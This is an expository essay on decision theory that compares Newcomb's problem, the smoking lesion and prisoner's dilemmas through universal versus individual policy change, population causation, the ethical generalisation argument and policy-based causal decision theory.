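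Schwarz also describes a version in which the desire to smoke is strong enough to make universal abstention puzzling again. The gene makes carriers crave smoking so much that they would rather smoke and get cancer than abstain and stay well, while other people have at most a weak wish to smoke. The person deciding doesn't have the gene but can't tell. Given what they want, carriers have good reason to smoke, and all of them do. Abstaining is therefore very good news, because it indicates that one lacks the gene, so EDT recommends it while CDT recommends smoking. A ban could keep carriers from smoking, but as many people would get cancer as before. Carriers would never choose to abstain while they had this craving, so a population that abstained freely would have to be one without the gene.

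Bas van Fraassen suggested a gene that acts later still, affecting whether someone who intends to smoke does so. Ahmed replies that such a person is choosing only whether to try to smoke. Trying is not evidence of the gene, so EDT recommends it. The test needs the same adjustment. The policy everyone can adopt is to try not to smoke, and if the gene makes some carriers smoke anyway, not everyone will abstain. The same number of people have the gene whether or not people try to abstain.

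### When the lesion works through the decision rule

Most people who abstain do so because they don't care for cigarettes. The 3.65% may not apply to a woman who likes them and abstains only because abstaining would be good news. *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?* makes this point with a medical study. If the subjects didn't know that the gene and the behaviour were connected, their figures are weak evidence about someone who abstains because of that connection. The figures do carry over if the subjects knew as much as she does and some of them reasoned as she does, and in that case, according to the post, she should abstain.

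To produce those figures, the lesion would have to affect how people reason. Ahmed thought this absurd. He argued that a lesion that promotes smoking must also promote it among people who have never heard that smoking is correlated with cancer. Those people would make the same choice under EDT and CDT, so the lesion can't be making them smoke by converting them from one theory to the other. It must work some other way, presumably by affecting their desires.

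Neal replies that Ahmed has assumed a population in which some people are ignorant, and describes one in which nobody is. Everyone once believed, wrongly, that smoking was correlated with cancer but did not cause it. They all wanted to smoke, but wanted much more to avoid cancer. Some smoked and some abstained. Later research found that smoking was now in fact correlated with cancer, but a trial that randomly assigned people to smoke or abstain, and enforced the assignment, found no difference in cancer rates. Interviewers found no difference between smokers and abstainers in what they believed or wanted. Neal concludes that the only explanation left is a lesion that causes cancer and also leads people to decide by a rule such as CDT. He admits that this story is implausible, but thinks it is not much more implausible than the usual one.

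Eells raised a different objection, that a lesion could not influence which rule a rational person uses, because rational people with the same beliefs and desires would use the same rule. Neal answers that this holds only if none of them has made a mistake about decision theory. Whichever side is right, the dispute over Newcomb's problem shows that thoughtful people make such mistakes and persist in them for decades.

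In Neal's world there is no tickle to notice before the decision, so smoking is evidence of the lesion and EDT says to abstain. Neal would still smoke. He compares abstaining to noticing that people who seem rational to you get cancer more often than people who seem irrational, and then trying to avoid cancer by doing things you consider irrational. He is less sure that smokers can still tell abstainers, "You could have done better", because abstainers lack the lesion that makes people reason as smokers do and could have chosen to smoke only through an unusual effort.

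The trial in Neal's story shows that enforced abstention would have no effect on cancer rates. A universal change of policy is harder to imagine there, because the lesion influences which policy a person follows. The test puts the change before the lesion forms, so people would need to have a policy before the event that gives them one. That makes sense only if something else, such as teaching, can also determine a person's policy. If teachers could get carriers to abstain despite the lesion, there would still be 2,060 cancers. If they couldn't, everyone would abstain only in a population with few carriers or none.

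A predictor that reads people's decision rules raises no such difficulty, because there the rule comes first and the prediction follows from it.

A lesion that weakens the will falls between one that affects desires and one that affects decision rules. A commenter on *Smoking lesion as a counterexample to CDT* describes a lesion that makes people like smoking, bad at resisting it and good at talking themselves into it. Even if a woman already knew she liked cigarettes, giving in would be further evidence that she had the lesion. The commenter thinks she should treat this as Newcomb's problem and abstain. But carriers of this lesion could all abstain if their friends hid the cigarettes, and that wouldn't make them any healthier.

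### When the lesion fixes the act

At the extreme, every carrier smokes and nobody else does. A commenter on another LessWrong post, *The Smoking Lesion*, saw two ways to interpret someone who considers abstaining in such a world. The lesion, if she has it, may lead her to smoke through some mixture of logic, rationalisation and impulse, so that she could not have decided otherwise. Or she may be the first to break the pattern and get cancer without having smoked.

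The number of cancers under universal abstention depends on whether we suppose the pattern can break. If it can't, a population of 10,000 abstainers contains no carriers, and the 1% risk for non-carriers gives 100 cancers. If it breaks, the 2,000 carriers are still there and 2,060 people get cancer. When the pattern is unbreakable, we can't change what carriers do while leaving them carriers, so "everyone abstains, with the mechanism fixed" describes an impossible situation. Another commenter pointed out that one can say the same of Newcomb's problem, and a predictor that never errs does raise a similar difficulty.

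### What EDT advises once everyone abstains

Suppose the change has happened, with the mechanism held fixed. All 10,000 people abstain, and 20.6% of them get cancer. A follower of EDT who can't tell whether she has the lesion is deciding whether to take up smoking. Abstaining has an expected value of 794,000 for her. To calculate the expected value of smoking, she needs the cancer rate among smokers, but there are none.

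If she thinks that a new smoker would resemble the old ones, with a 69% chance of having the lesion, smoking is worth about 312,500 and she goes on abstaining. If she thinks that a new smoker would be an ordinary member of the population, smoking is worth 795,000 and she smokes. EDT favours abstaining once a new smoker's chance of having the lesion is above about 20.1%, barely more than the 20% for everyone else. So a community of evidentialists could go on abstaining for generations because they slightly suspect that a new smoker would be more likely than other people to have the lesion, even though none of them has ever met a smoker.

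Abram Demski's post *Smoking Lesion Steelman* starts from the same difficulty. The usual problem says that people with the lesion are more likely to smoke, but if everyone follows EDT and EDT says to abstain, people with the lesion are no more likely to smoke than anyone else. Demski therefore calls the problem ill-posed and builds a version in which the agents can follow EDT.

A factory has made equal numbers of two kinds of robot. Smoke-lovers gain 10 from smoking, and the others lose 1 because cigarettes cost money. A hunter with a list of serial numbers destroys every smoke-lover, whether or not it smokes, and being destroyed is a loss of 100 for any robot. A robot's tastes affect its calculation of what to do, but the part of it that holds beliefs has no access to them, which rules out the tickle defence. Every robot also has a tiny chance of acting at random, so there are always a few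 smokers to learn from.

If the robots smoked only at random, smoking would be no evidence of being on the hunter's list. A smoke-lover would expect −40 from smoking and −50 from abstaining, so it would smoke. But if all the smoke-lovers smoked, smoking would be a near-certain sign of being on the list. A smoke-lover would then expect −90 from smoking and about 0 from abstaining, so it would abstain. The robots settle between these two cases, with smoke-lovers smoking slightly more often than chance alone would produce. One commenter's formula gives them a smoking rate one and a half times that of the other robots. Smoke-lovers then make up 60% of the few smokers, and a smoke-lover expects −50 from either choice.

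Demski regards this as a flaw in EDT, because smoking doesn't put a robot on the list. Smoke-lovers that followed CDT would all smoke and be 10 better off. He concedes that a robot ignorant of its own tastes is badly designed, and that the result may depend on the particular kind of ignorance. Another commenter thought the calculation was inconsistent, because a smoke-lover allows that it might not be one but still counts the pleasure that only a smoke-lover would get.

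The same commenter changed the payoffs so that the ignorance hurts CDT instead. Smoke-lovers now gain 10 from smoking if the hunter will destroy them and lose 90 if he won't, while the other robots never want to smoke. A smoke-lover that follows CDT gives itself an even chance of being on the list, so it values smoking at −40 and abstains. One that follows EDT reasons that only a smoke-lover would smoke, so the hunter will destroy it if it smokes. It therefore smokes and gains 10.

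## What happens if everyone changes and what happens if one person does

A universal policy change alters both what each person does and what everyone around her does. If she ends up richer, the money may come from her own new policy or from other people's. She can change at most her own, so a group may gain a great deal by changing together even though each member would lose by changing alone.

### Splitting the comparison

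Write Y(own policy, others' policy) for the average outcome of a person who follows one policy while everyone else follows the same policy or a different one. Let 0 be the present policy and 1 the new one. Y(0,0) is then her outcome if nobody changes, Y(1,0) her outcome if she alone changes, and Y(1,1) her outcome if everyone does. The gain from a universal change has two parts:

Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) = [Y(1,0) − Y(0,0)] + [Y(1,1) − Y(1,0)]

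The left-hand bracket is the own-policy effect, the change in her outcome when she alone switches. The right-hand bracket is the others' effect, the further change when everyone else switches too. The equation holds for any numbers because the two Y(1,0) terms cancel. As before, the policy change comes early and the mechanism stays fixed.

Statisticians draw a matching distinction when one subject's treatment can affect another subject's result, which they call interference. Vaccination is the usual example, because a person benefits both from her own injection and from her neighbours' injections, which make them less likely to infect her. Michael Hudgens and Elizabeth Halloran defined the effects involved in 2008. Their total effect compares a treated person in a group where treatment is common with an untreated person in a group where it is rare, and it equals a direct effect plus an indirect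 one. Without interference, the indirect effect is zero and the total effect equals the direct effect, as Buchanan notes in the lecture slides *Causation in Networks*.

Hudgens and Halloran's indirect effect is the effect on an untreated person, so in their version the neighbours change first and the person second. The order makes no difference in the three cases below, though it does in some others.

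In Newcomb's problem, the predictor judges each person separately. If one of 10,000 two-boxers had been a one-boxer instead, she would have had a 99% chance of a full box whatever the others did. Her expected gain of 979,000 comes entirely from her own policy. In the smoking lesion, a person who abstains alone gives up a pleasure worth 1,000, and she is no healthier if other people abstain too.

The third case is a prisoner's dilemma, in which two people choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. It uses the payoffs Yudkowsky and Soares give for a version between psychological twins, but the players here are strangers. Each player receives 1,000,000 if both cooperate and 1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 1,001,000 and the cooperator receives nothing. A lottery sorts 10,000 strangers into pairs, and all of them currently defect but might switch to cooperating.

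| Switch | Nobody switches, Y(0,0) | She alone switches, Y(1,0) | Everyone switches, Y(1,1) | Own-policy effect | Others' effect | Universal change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem: to one-boxing | 11,000 | 990,000 | 990,000 | +979,000 | 0 | +979,000 |
| Smoking lesion: to abstaining | 795,000 | 794,000 | 794,000 | −1,000 | 0 | −1,000 |
| Dilemma between strangers: to cooperating | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 | −1,000 | +1,000,000 | +999,000 |

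The prisoner's dilemma passes the test of universal policy change as clearly as Newcomb's problem does. When everyone switches to cooperating, the share of people in the favourable state, having a partner who cooperates, rises from none to all. The average payoff rises by slightly more than it does in Newcomb's problem. So if passing the test were a reason to take one box, it would also be a reason to cooperate with a stranger whose choice has nothing to do with one's own. But the dilemma belongs with the smoking lesion when judged by the own-policy effect, because a person who switches alone loses 1,000 in both.

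Someone who switches to cooperating loses 1,000 and gives her partner 1,000,000, so the population as a whole gains 999,000. By contrast, a person who becomes a one-boxer before the predictor examines her receives the benefit herself, because the predictor then fills her box.

The universal test gives the answers many people wanted for the boxes and the lesion because other people's policies have no effect on one's own outcome in either case. Changing one person's policy and leaving everyone else's alone better isolates the difference between a predictor and a lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares make a comparison of this kind. In it, a follower of CDT would gladly bind herself in advance to one-boxing, but would refuse to bind herself to abstaining from smoking or to secretly bind herself to cooperating with a stranger.

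### Causes in a population

The philosopher Ronald Giere defined causation using the same universal comparison. *Comparative Causation at Multiple Levels and Across Scientific Disciplines* (Weber and De Vreese, 2017) presents his definition as a comparison between two imagined versions of a real population, one in which everyone has the factor C and one in which nobody does. C is a positive causal factor for an effect E if E is more frequent when everyone has C, a negative one if E is less frequent, and causally irrelevant if the frequencies are equal. For example, smoking is a positive causal factor for lung cancer in Belgium if lung cancer would be more frequent when every Belgian was forced to smoke than when every Belgian was forbidden to.

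Weber and De Vreese think the definition suits policy makers, who could produce such populations with a ban or a compulsory vaccination. The definition also distinguishes causation from correlation. Sheep with two copies of a certain gene variant have black wool, so the colour is correlated with the variant, but painting every sheep black would not give more of them the variant.

Abstaining in the smoking lesion is like painting the sheep. Universal abstention leaves the number of cancers unchanged, so smoking is causally irrelevant to cancer by Giere's definition, whereas a policy of one-boxing is a positive causal factor for a full box. The test of universal policy change is almost the same as Giere's definition, with a policy as the factor and the favourable state as the effect, so it has the same problem that Elliott Sober found in the definition in 1982.

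Mayo (1986), in *Understanding Frequency-Dependent Causation*, quotes Sober's main example. Monarch butterflies taste unpleasant to blue jays, which avoid them. Another species tastes good, but some of its members look like monarchs. While these mimics are rare, they have 10 offspring each and non-mimics have 5. If mimics became common, the disguise would stop helping and they too would have only 5. The average is therefore 5 whether every butterfly is a mimic or none is, which makes mimicry causally irrelevant by Giere's definition, even though rare mimics have more offspring because they are mimics.

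A lone mimic gains 5 offspring from her own disguise and would lose 5 if all the others acquired it, so the others' effect cancels the own-policy effect. The size of each effect also depends on the order of the changes. If a non-mimic surrounded by mimics still has 5 offspring, then both effects are zero when the others change first and the individual changes afterwards. For someone choosing while other people carry on as they are, it makes sense to count her own change first.

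Collier (1983), in *Frequency-Dependent Causation*, defended Giere. In an example of his that Mayo reports, everyone in the crowd at a baseball game stands up, and nobody sees better than when everyone was sitting. Collier answered that standing doesn't cause a better view in the crowd as a whole, but does in smaller groups such as the back row. Giere preferred to amend the definition. He treated the proportion of mimics as part of the environment and compared what would happen if all or none of a subgroup were mimics, where the subgroup is too small to change the overall proportion much. When the subgroup has only one member, that comparison is the own-policy effect.

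Mayo found neither reply adequate. Collier's requires giving up claims we ordinarily make about whole populations, and Giere's depends on a small subgroup that may respond differently from everyone else. Her own solution is that all members of a population can have a rare property as long as they don't have it at the same time.

She illustrates it with laboratory mice, whose blood pressure rises if a researcher takes them out of a cage after most of their companions have gone. Comparing all the mice in their cages with all the mice outside would show almost no difference. But each mouse can take a turn among the last to leave, and the researcher can average the results. Likewise, each butterfly can be a rare mimic in an imagined population where most of the others are not mimics. Averaging over the butterflies gives 10 offspring for rare mimics, against 5 without that advantage. In effect,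 Mayo averages the own-policy effect over the whole population, which avoids Giere's problem with unusual subgroups.

Sober (1985), in *What Would Happen if Everyone Did It?*, maintained that his criticisms still stood, and Mayo, in *How Everyone Can Have a Rare Property*, answered that they had never been a problem for Giere's original account. On Sober's own view, given in Sober and Papineau's *Causal Factors, Causal Inference, Causal Explanation*, a positive causal factor must raise every individual's chance of the effect when all other relevant factors are held fixed. A weaker version requires only that it raise someone's chance and lower nobody's. If we count other people's behaviour among the factors held fixed, a policy of one-boxing raises each person's chance of a full box whatever the others do, but cooperating with a stranger never raises the cooperator's own payoff. Sober and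 Mayo disagree about how to define a cause, but either approach would separate Newcomb's problem from the prisoner's dilemma.

### The same question in ethics

People often ask "What if everyone did that?" to criticise someone. In the 1950s and 1960s, the philosopher Marcus Singer turned the question into what he called the generalisation argument, which holds that if everyone's doing something would have disastrous or undesirable consequences, no one ought to do it. *What If Everyone Did That?* (Salomon, 2025) gives the example of a man about to drop litter in a neighbourhood where most people take their rubbish home. His one piece would make no noticeable difference to the street, but if everyone littered, the street would be unpleasant for everyone, including him.

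The argument is that the man shouldn't do what suits him while other people bear the inconvenience of keeping the street clean, not that he would be better off keeping his litter. If it works at all, it gives people a reason to accept a small loss from their own policy for the sake of what everyone achieves together. In Newcomb's problem, the woman cares only about her own money, and she couldn't use a moral duty of this kind to work out how to get more of it.

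The argument also condemns many harmless acts. *Act Consequentialism Without Free Rides*, a paper on fitting such reasoning into a morality based on consequences, gives the example of a canoe that would sink if everybody sat in it, though it is fine for one person to do so. The paper describes the moral philosopher Brad Hooker's proposal to ask what would happen if everyone *felt free* to do something. Few people want to sit in any particular canoe, so it would stay afloat. But the answer then depends on what people want. Feeling free to hunt may do little damage in one generation and a great deal in the next, if more people take up hunting.

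Moral theories that judge rules by what would happen if everyone accepted them face a further difficulty. If everyone accepts a rule against theft, nobody steals, and a rule for punishing thieves looks like a waste of effort. Hooker therefore judges rules by what would happen if 90% of people accepted them. Critics have called the figure arbitrary, and Hooker himself worries about it. Michael Ridge suggested averaging a rule's results over every level of acceptance, while Holly Smith suggested judging a rule by the level of acceptance at which it does best. Neither suggestion depends on how many people actually accept the rule.

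Salomon argues that changing the percentage can't solve the problem. A world of complete pacifists would be peaceful, but in the actual world a pacifist could not defend herself or anyone else against an attack. The world would be just as peaceful if everyone followed a rule that forbids violence until someone else is violent and then requires killing as many people as possible. Salomon also imagines a world where gifts to charity would end poverty if 90% of well-off people gave. Fewer give, and the people who run the charities resent this so much that they do more harm than good with the money. Under the 90% test, people should give, although each actual gift makes things worse. One can construct a similar example for any other percentage. In all these cases Y(1,1) is excellent and Y(1,0) is bad, as in the dilemma between strangers.

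Another response is to describe the act more fully. David Lyons argued in 1965 that if the description leaves out no relevant circumstance, asking what would happen if everyone did the same leads to the same verdict as asking about the single act. The man in Salomon's example drops litter where hardly anyone else does. If other people did only that, they too would litter only in places that stay clean. Other philosophers have disputed this equivalence with examples in which harm begins only when enough people act. Still, including other people's behaviour in the description removes most of the contrast between one person acting and everyone acting. Similarly, each of Mayo's butterflies can be a rare mimic without all of them being mimics at once.

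Salomon would ask "What if everyone did that?" only to criticise people who make exceptions of themselves. A man who litters, for example, enjoys a street that his neighbours keep clean. A person who defects against a cooperator may deserve similar criticism. A two-boxer doesn't, because she doesn't benefit from anything one-boxers give up. A smoker whose habit is harmless doesn't deserve it either. The moral version of the question therefore doesn't support one-boxing, even though Newcomb's problem passes the universal test.

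### Strangers and voters

Neal denies that the benefit of universal cooperation gives a selfish person any reason to cooperate. In his version of the dilemma, Alice and Sue are embezzlers who have each authorised a payment of $1 million to the other. On the last morning, each learns that she can cancel that payment and send $1,000 to herself instead. They will never see each other again, and neither cares what happens to the other. If embezzlers like them form pairs at random, those who leave the payment alone end up $1,000 poorer on average than those who cancel it, so they can't cite their wealth in defence of their choice, as one-boxers can.

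Cooperators can look more successful if people form pairs within groups. Suppose there are two groups of 5,000. In one, 90% cooperate, and in the other 10% do.

| | Cooperators' average | Defectors' average |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly cooperative group | about $900,000 | about $901,000 |
| Mostly uncooperative group | about $100,000 | about $101,000 |
| Both groups together | about $820,000 | about $181,000 |

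Cooperators do far better overall than defectors because most of them belong to the cooperative group, but within each group they do $1,000 worse. The group plays the same role as the lesion in the smoking case. Neal would defect, because people can't change which group they come from.

EDT can still recommend cooperation between strangers. Suppose Alice considers herself a typical embezzler, and her knowledge of embezzlers is equivalent to having seen 100 of them choose, with 50 cooperating. She should then put the chance that Sue cooperates at 51 in 101 if she cooperates herself, and 50 in 101 if she defects. That difference of about one percentage point is worth roughly $9,900, far more than the $1,000 she gives up by cooperating. Neal calculates that EDT favours cooperating as long as her knowledge is equivalent to fewer than about 1,000 evenly divided cases. With more experience than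 that, her own choice is too weak as evidence about Sue to justify giving up the $1,000. The own-policy effect is −$1,000 however much she has seen.

David Lewis argued that each prisoner faces a Newcomb problem in which the other prisoner serves as a rough simulation of her. Neal objects that Sue's choice would predict the choice of Mary, another similar embezzler, just as well as it predicts Alice's, because nobody has examined Alice in particular. If Alice alone had been more cooperative, Sue would still have made the same choice, whereas a predictor that studied Alice would have predicted differently. Neal instead compares the dilemma to a Newcomb problem with a single prediction for a whole population.

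He treats voting the same way. Suppose a referendum passes only if more than half of the 10,000 eligible people vote yes, and 6,000 of them support it. Voting costs 10, and each supporter gains 1,000 if the referendum passes.

- If no supporter votes, each gets 0.
- If one votes alone, she loses 10.
- If all the supporters vote, each gains 990.

The own-policy effect of voting is −10 and the others' effect is +1,000. But the own-policy effect depends on turnout. If exactly 5,000 other people vote yes, one more vote passes the measure and gains the voter 990. A selfish supporter should therefore vote if she thinks the chance of this is above 1%, but in a large election the chance is usually far lower.

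Voting can be reasonable for people who care about others. Neal cites a calculation by Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan in which the chance of deciding an election falls as the electorate grows, but the total benefit to the population grows in proportion, so the expected benefit can still justify the effort of voting. Similarly, an embezzler who valued a dollar for her partner at more than a tenth of a cent for herself would leave the $1 million payment alone. Neal thinks the discomfort people feel about defecting is a moral intuition of this sort, which the story's completely selfish characters don't share.

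He also describes an election in which treating one's own vote as evidence has an odd result. A woman supports the liberal candidate, but she is conscientious, and most conscientious people support the conservative. She thinks her decision whether to vote is evidence of what other conscientious people will do, but not of what anyone else will do. EDT then advises her to stay at home, because voting would be evidence of a high turnout for the conservative. CDT may also advise her to stay at home, but only because one vote is so unlikely to matter.

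### When the choices are linked

Neal's embezzlers choose independently, apart from whatever background they share. *Act Consequentialism Without Free Rides* defends cooperation for people whose decisions are more closely connected. A voter called Molly wonders whether to stay at home and asks what would happen if everyone did that. According to the paper, she is best understood as asking what would happen if everyone who decides as she does reached the same conclusion. That group includes other supporters of her candidate who are wondering whether to bother voting, but need not include the candidate's opponents.

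For such people, Y(1,0) may describe something that couldn't happen, or hardly ever would. We can put the strength of the connection into the dilemma with a number r, the amount by which one person's switching to cooperation raises the probability that her partner also cooperates:

Gain from cooperating = −1,000 + r × 1,000,000

If r is 0, only the own-policy effect remains and she loses 1,000. If r is 1, as with a perfect psychological twin, she gains 999,000, the full benefit of the universal change. She breaks even when r is 0.001, so cooperating can benefit her even when the connection is very weak.

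The decision theories differ on what can count towards r. A follower of CDT counts only her causal influence on her partner, which is zero, while a follower of EDT counts any evidence her choice provides. *Act Consequentialism Without Free Rides* uses functional decision theory, whose followers count causal influence and subjunctive dependence, the relation between two systems whose behaviour follows from the same decision function. Suppose an agent's partner is equally likely to follow CDT, and so defect, or to decide exactly as she does. Then r is one half and she should expect to gain 499,000.

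The paper rejects EDT partly because it makes Molly's decision depend on her not knowing whether her fellow supporters will vote. If she were certain that they would, her own vote would be no evidence about theirs, and under EDT she should stay at home. But people who ask "What if everyone did that?" usually want to do their part even when they know that others will. EDT can also count the wrong evidence. If Molly's candidate is likely to win only when an economic depression is on its way, voting becomes a sign of the depression. Under functional decision theory, she would ignore that sign, because the depression doesn't depend on how she or anyone like her decides.

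But the theory has no settled way to measure how similar two people's reasoning must be. *Act Consequentialism Without Free Rides* leaves this as an adjustable parameter and accepts that its value will depend partly on the verdicts a theorist wants. That may be useful in ethics, where one can adjust a theory to fit firm moral convictions. It helps much less when a woman wants to know whether cooperating with a stranger will make her richer, since the answer changes when r passes one in a thousand. If she and the stranger went to similar schools, they may reason somewhat alike. Functional decision theorists can treat that likeness as a partial copy of her decision, while Neal treats it as a common cause that she can't control, like the lesion.

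## From a good policy to a rational act

In Newcomb's problem, a woman can expect $979,000 more if she was a one-boxer when the predictor studied her, whatever policies other people follow. But she chooses afterwards, when the opaque box is already full or empty. Someone could agree that it paid her to be a one-boxer then and still think she should take both boxes now.

An argument from the policy to the act runs as follows:

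1. One-boxing was the best policy for her to have when the predictor studied her.
2. A rational act is one that the best policy prescribes.
3. So it is rational for her to take one box.

In the smoking lesion, the same reasoning favours smoking, because a policy of abstaining leaves her 1,000 worse off and has no effect on the lesion. Anyone who accepts premise 2 therefore reaches both popular answers without relying on what a whole population does.

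Few people dispute Premise 1, which follows from the predictor's accuracy if the predictor responds to her policy. Premise 2 is much more controversial, though it is harmless in everyday life, where a policy usually matters only through the acts it leads to. Carrying an umbrella whenever the forecast is bad is a good policy because carrying one on each of those days is a good idea. A policy of one-boxing also makes money apart from the acts it leads to, because the predictor detects the policy and fills the box.

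### Binding oneself in advance

Even followers of CDT accept premise 1. Suppose the predictor has not yet examined a follower of CDT, and she can buy a device that will make her take only the opaque box. Without it she will take both boxes and the predictor will probably foresee this, so she should be willing to pay up to $979,000 for it. But she would want at least $1,000 to let a similar device stop her from smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same comparison and cite Burgess's *The Newcomb Problem* (2004) for it.

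This is the test of universal policy change applied to one person. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, offered it as a preliminary answer to a challenge from Nozick, who had asked one-boxers why dominance is the wrong guide for the boxes but the right one for the genetic cases. Nozick favoured taking both boxes, but he warned others who agreed with him not to consider the matter settled if nobody could find a difference, because they would still have to explain why the genetic cases seem clear and the boxes don't.

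Followers of EDT also want to bind themselves to one-boxing. Whether they would refuse to bind themselves to abstain depends on when they get the chance. In Newcomb's Soda, where the drinks are assigned at random, a commitment made before drinking is no evidence about the prize, so a follower of EDT would commit herself to vanilla, as a follower of CDT would. But if people are born with a lesion that makes them like smoking, those without it may be more willing to give up cigarettes for good. Agreeing to the binding device would then be evidence of not having the lesion, and a follower of EDT might even pay for it. The binding test therefore separates Newcomb's problem from the smoking lesion by the standards of CDT, but not always by those of EDT.

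Yudkowsky posed Newcomb's problem and the soda problem, both with 90% accuracy, to four friends who had never heard of Newcomb's problem. One took both boxes and chose vanilla ice cream. The other three took one box and also settled on vanilla, though one of them had first said chocolate. The sample is small, but the answers are some evidence against Nozick's 1993 suggestion that people weigh evidential and causal reasons and one-box because the evidential stakes are so much larger. The stakes are just as lopsided in the soda problem, yet the three who took one box didn't act on them.

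Burgess divided Newcomb's problem into a stage before the predictor has gathered its information and a stage after. He thought the agent should commit herself to one-boxing in the first stage, but that the evidence clearly supported two-boxing as the rational option in the second. More generally, Burgess (2012), in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, distinguishes having a reason to intend an act from having a reason to do it.

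He compares the boxes with the toxin puzzle, which the philosopher Gregory Kavka published in 1983 and Spohn (2012) retells in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*. A scientist offers $10,000 to anyone who, by midnight, intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin causes a few hours of misery and no lasting harm. A brain scan at midnight checks for the intention, and the money depends only on the result. Before midnight, there is an excellent reason to intend to drink. By noon, the money has been won or lost, and drinking would only make the person ill. If Burgess is right, premise 1 is true and premise 2 is false.

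### The policy in a causal graph

We can see why the two commitments differ in value by drawing the policy as a separate item in a causal graph, where each arrow stands for a direct causal influence. Barnett's Oxford thesis, *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, does this for both problems. The graphs below leave out the items for luck and for the predictor's mistakes.

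**Newcomb's problem**

- policy → act → payoff
- policy → prediction → opaque box → payoff

**Smoking lesion**

- lesion → policy → act → payoff
- lesion → cancer → payoff

In Newcomb's problem, the policy causes both the act and the prediction. In the smoking lesion, the lesion causes both cancer and the policy that leads to smoking.

To evaluate an option with such a graph, we intervene on one item. We set its value, delete any arrows leading into it, and follow the consequences along the arrows leading out. CDT intervenes on the act, from which no arrow leads to the opaque box. Barnett proposes a "policy-based causal decision theory" that intervenes on the policy instead:

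value of an act = sum over outcomes of P(outcome | do(policy = performing that act)) × worth of the outcome

The word "do" marks an intervention rather than an observation. The agent finds the policy with the highest value and follows it. Setting the policy to one-boxing gives a 99% chance of a full box, while setting it to abstaining leaves the chance of having the lesion at 20%, so Barnett's agent takes one box and smokes.

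She would not smoke if she merely conditioned on her policy. A policy of abstaining is as good a sign of not having the lesion as the act of abstaining, so the values would be the same as EDT's. Barnett makes the same point against an evidential version of policy choice. So getting both popular answers takes two changes to EDT: judging policies instead of acts, and judging those policies by what they cause.

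*Standard and Non-Standard Newcomb Problems* (1987) describes a predictor that would fit the lesion graph better. The paper argues that cases of genetically influenced choice are equivalent to a story in which the predictor ensures its predictions are right by interfering with people's decisions. In that story, the arrow runs from the prediction to the choice. Resolving to one-box would gain a person nothing, because the prediction doesn't respond to her resolution.

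The graphs don't specify what counts as the policy. If the universe is deterministic, its initial state fixed what the woman would do, so without some limit, choosing a policy might amount to choosing how the universe began. Barnett limits the policy to the earliest physical thing that implements her way of deciding. In a person that is some collection of neurons, and in an AI it is the original source code.

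An example in the thesis shows that the right choice can depend on what counts as an agent's policy. Two students each build an agent, and the agents will play a prisoner's dilemma against each other. If a professor has written a complete decision procedure on a whiteboard and both students copy it, the text on the whiteboard is the policy of both agents. An intervention on it changes what both of them do, so each should cooperate. If the professor only told the students to use their favourite decision theory, and they happened to write identical programs, each program is a separate policy and neither influences the other. Each agent should then defect, even though the agents are as alike as in the first case.

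The same definition causes a problem in the smoking lesion. If the lesion shapes how a person decides, it might be part of the neurons that implement her policy. Intervening on the policy would then mean intervening on the lesion, and Barnett's theory would recommend abstaining. Barnett would rather treat the lesion as an outside influence, but concedes that where to draw the line in general "appears worryingly arbitrary". The line is easy enough to draw if the lesion only gives people a taste for cigarettes, but much harder to draw in Neal's version, where the lesion leads people to decide by one rule instead of another.

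### Choosing an act and choosing a policy

Barnett accepts premise 2 mainly on the grounds that a decision about one problem is never only about that problem. Someone who takes one box does so on principles that apply to every such case. A policy is a list of problems with an act for each, so anyone free to choose the acts is free to choose the list. Barnett concludes that someone who chooses to one-box also chooses to be, and to have been, the kind of agent who one-boxes.

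This doesn't adequately support the words "to have been". A woman who takes one box today makes it true that she is someone who takes one box today, but whether she was already such a person when the predictor examined her depends on whether anything has changed since. Barnett's formal theory rules out change by giving every agent probability 1 of acting on the policy she has had from the start. Even then, a follower of CDT can agree that her act reveals what her policy was but deny that the act gives her any control over that policy.

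Premise 2 also has to be kept apart from a cruder rule, that people should act as they would have bound themselves to act. Barnett shows what is wrong with that rule in an example based on a suggestion by the philosopher Hilary Greaves. A gym membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to you. If you registered your interest last year, you get $100 off. Registering and then joining would have been the best plan, with a gain of $50, but you can't remember whether you registered. If the probability that you did is p, joining gains you on average:

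p × $50 − (1 − p) × $50 = $100p − $50

So you should join only if p is above one half, however good the original plan was. Barnett's theory gives the same answer, because it compares policies that differ only in what you do now and holds last year's registration fixed. A critic could call this restriction ad hoc. Barnett answers that it comes from the problem itself, because if you are really unsure what you did last year, your present choice of policy can't have decided it.

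The woman in front of the boxes is also unsure about something in the past. According to Barnett, she should let the prediction vary with her policy, since the policy caused the prediction, whereas a policy of joining the gym today did not cause last year's registration. Followers of CDT would hold both the prediction and the registration fixed, because nothing she does today affects either.

### Experiments on decision theories

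In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) defends premise 2 by comparing decision theory with the testing of medicines. A pharmacist varies the treatment and sees what happens to the disease. A decision theorist can run a similar test as a thought experiment. She describes what the agent believes, imagines a situation in which those beliefs are accurate, and works out how well people do on average. She must first choose whether to vary people's acts or their decision theories.

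Suppose 200 people will meet the predictor. To test acts, a researcher waits until the boxes are ready, then draws lots to make 100 people take one box and 100 take both. The lots can't have affected the predictor, so on average the two groups have the same number of full boxes, and the people who take both end up $1,000 richer. To test decision theories, she draws lots before the predictor examines anyone, then teaches 100 people a theory that recommends one-boxing and the other 100 CDT. The predictor fills about 99 boxes for the first group and about one for the second, so the first group ends up far richer.

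Both experiments measure cause and effect, so Greene thinks that someone can favour one-boxing and still define expected utility causally, as CDT does. On his view, the dispute over Newcomb's problem is about which experiment is relevant to rationality.

In the smoking lesion, both experiments favour smoking, because about 20 people in each group of 100 have the lesion whether the researcher assigns acts or theories, and however early she draws the lots. Greene stipulates that the person deciding believes her decision theory never affects the lesion, since otherwise she would be facing Newcomb's problem. This is the same assumption as holding the mechanism fixed. He concludes that abstaining is irrational because it gives up a pleasure without preventing cancer, and he thinks this is a better explanation than saying that smoking is more intuitive.

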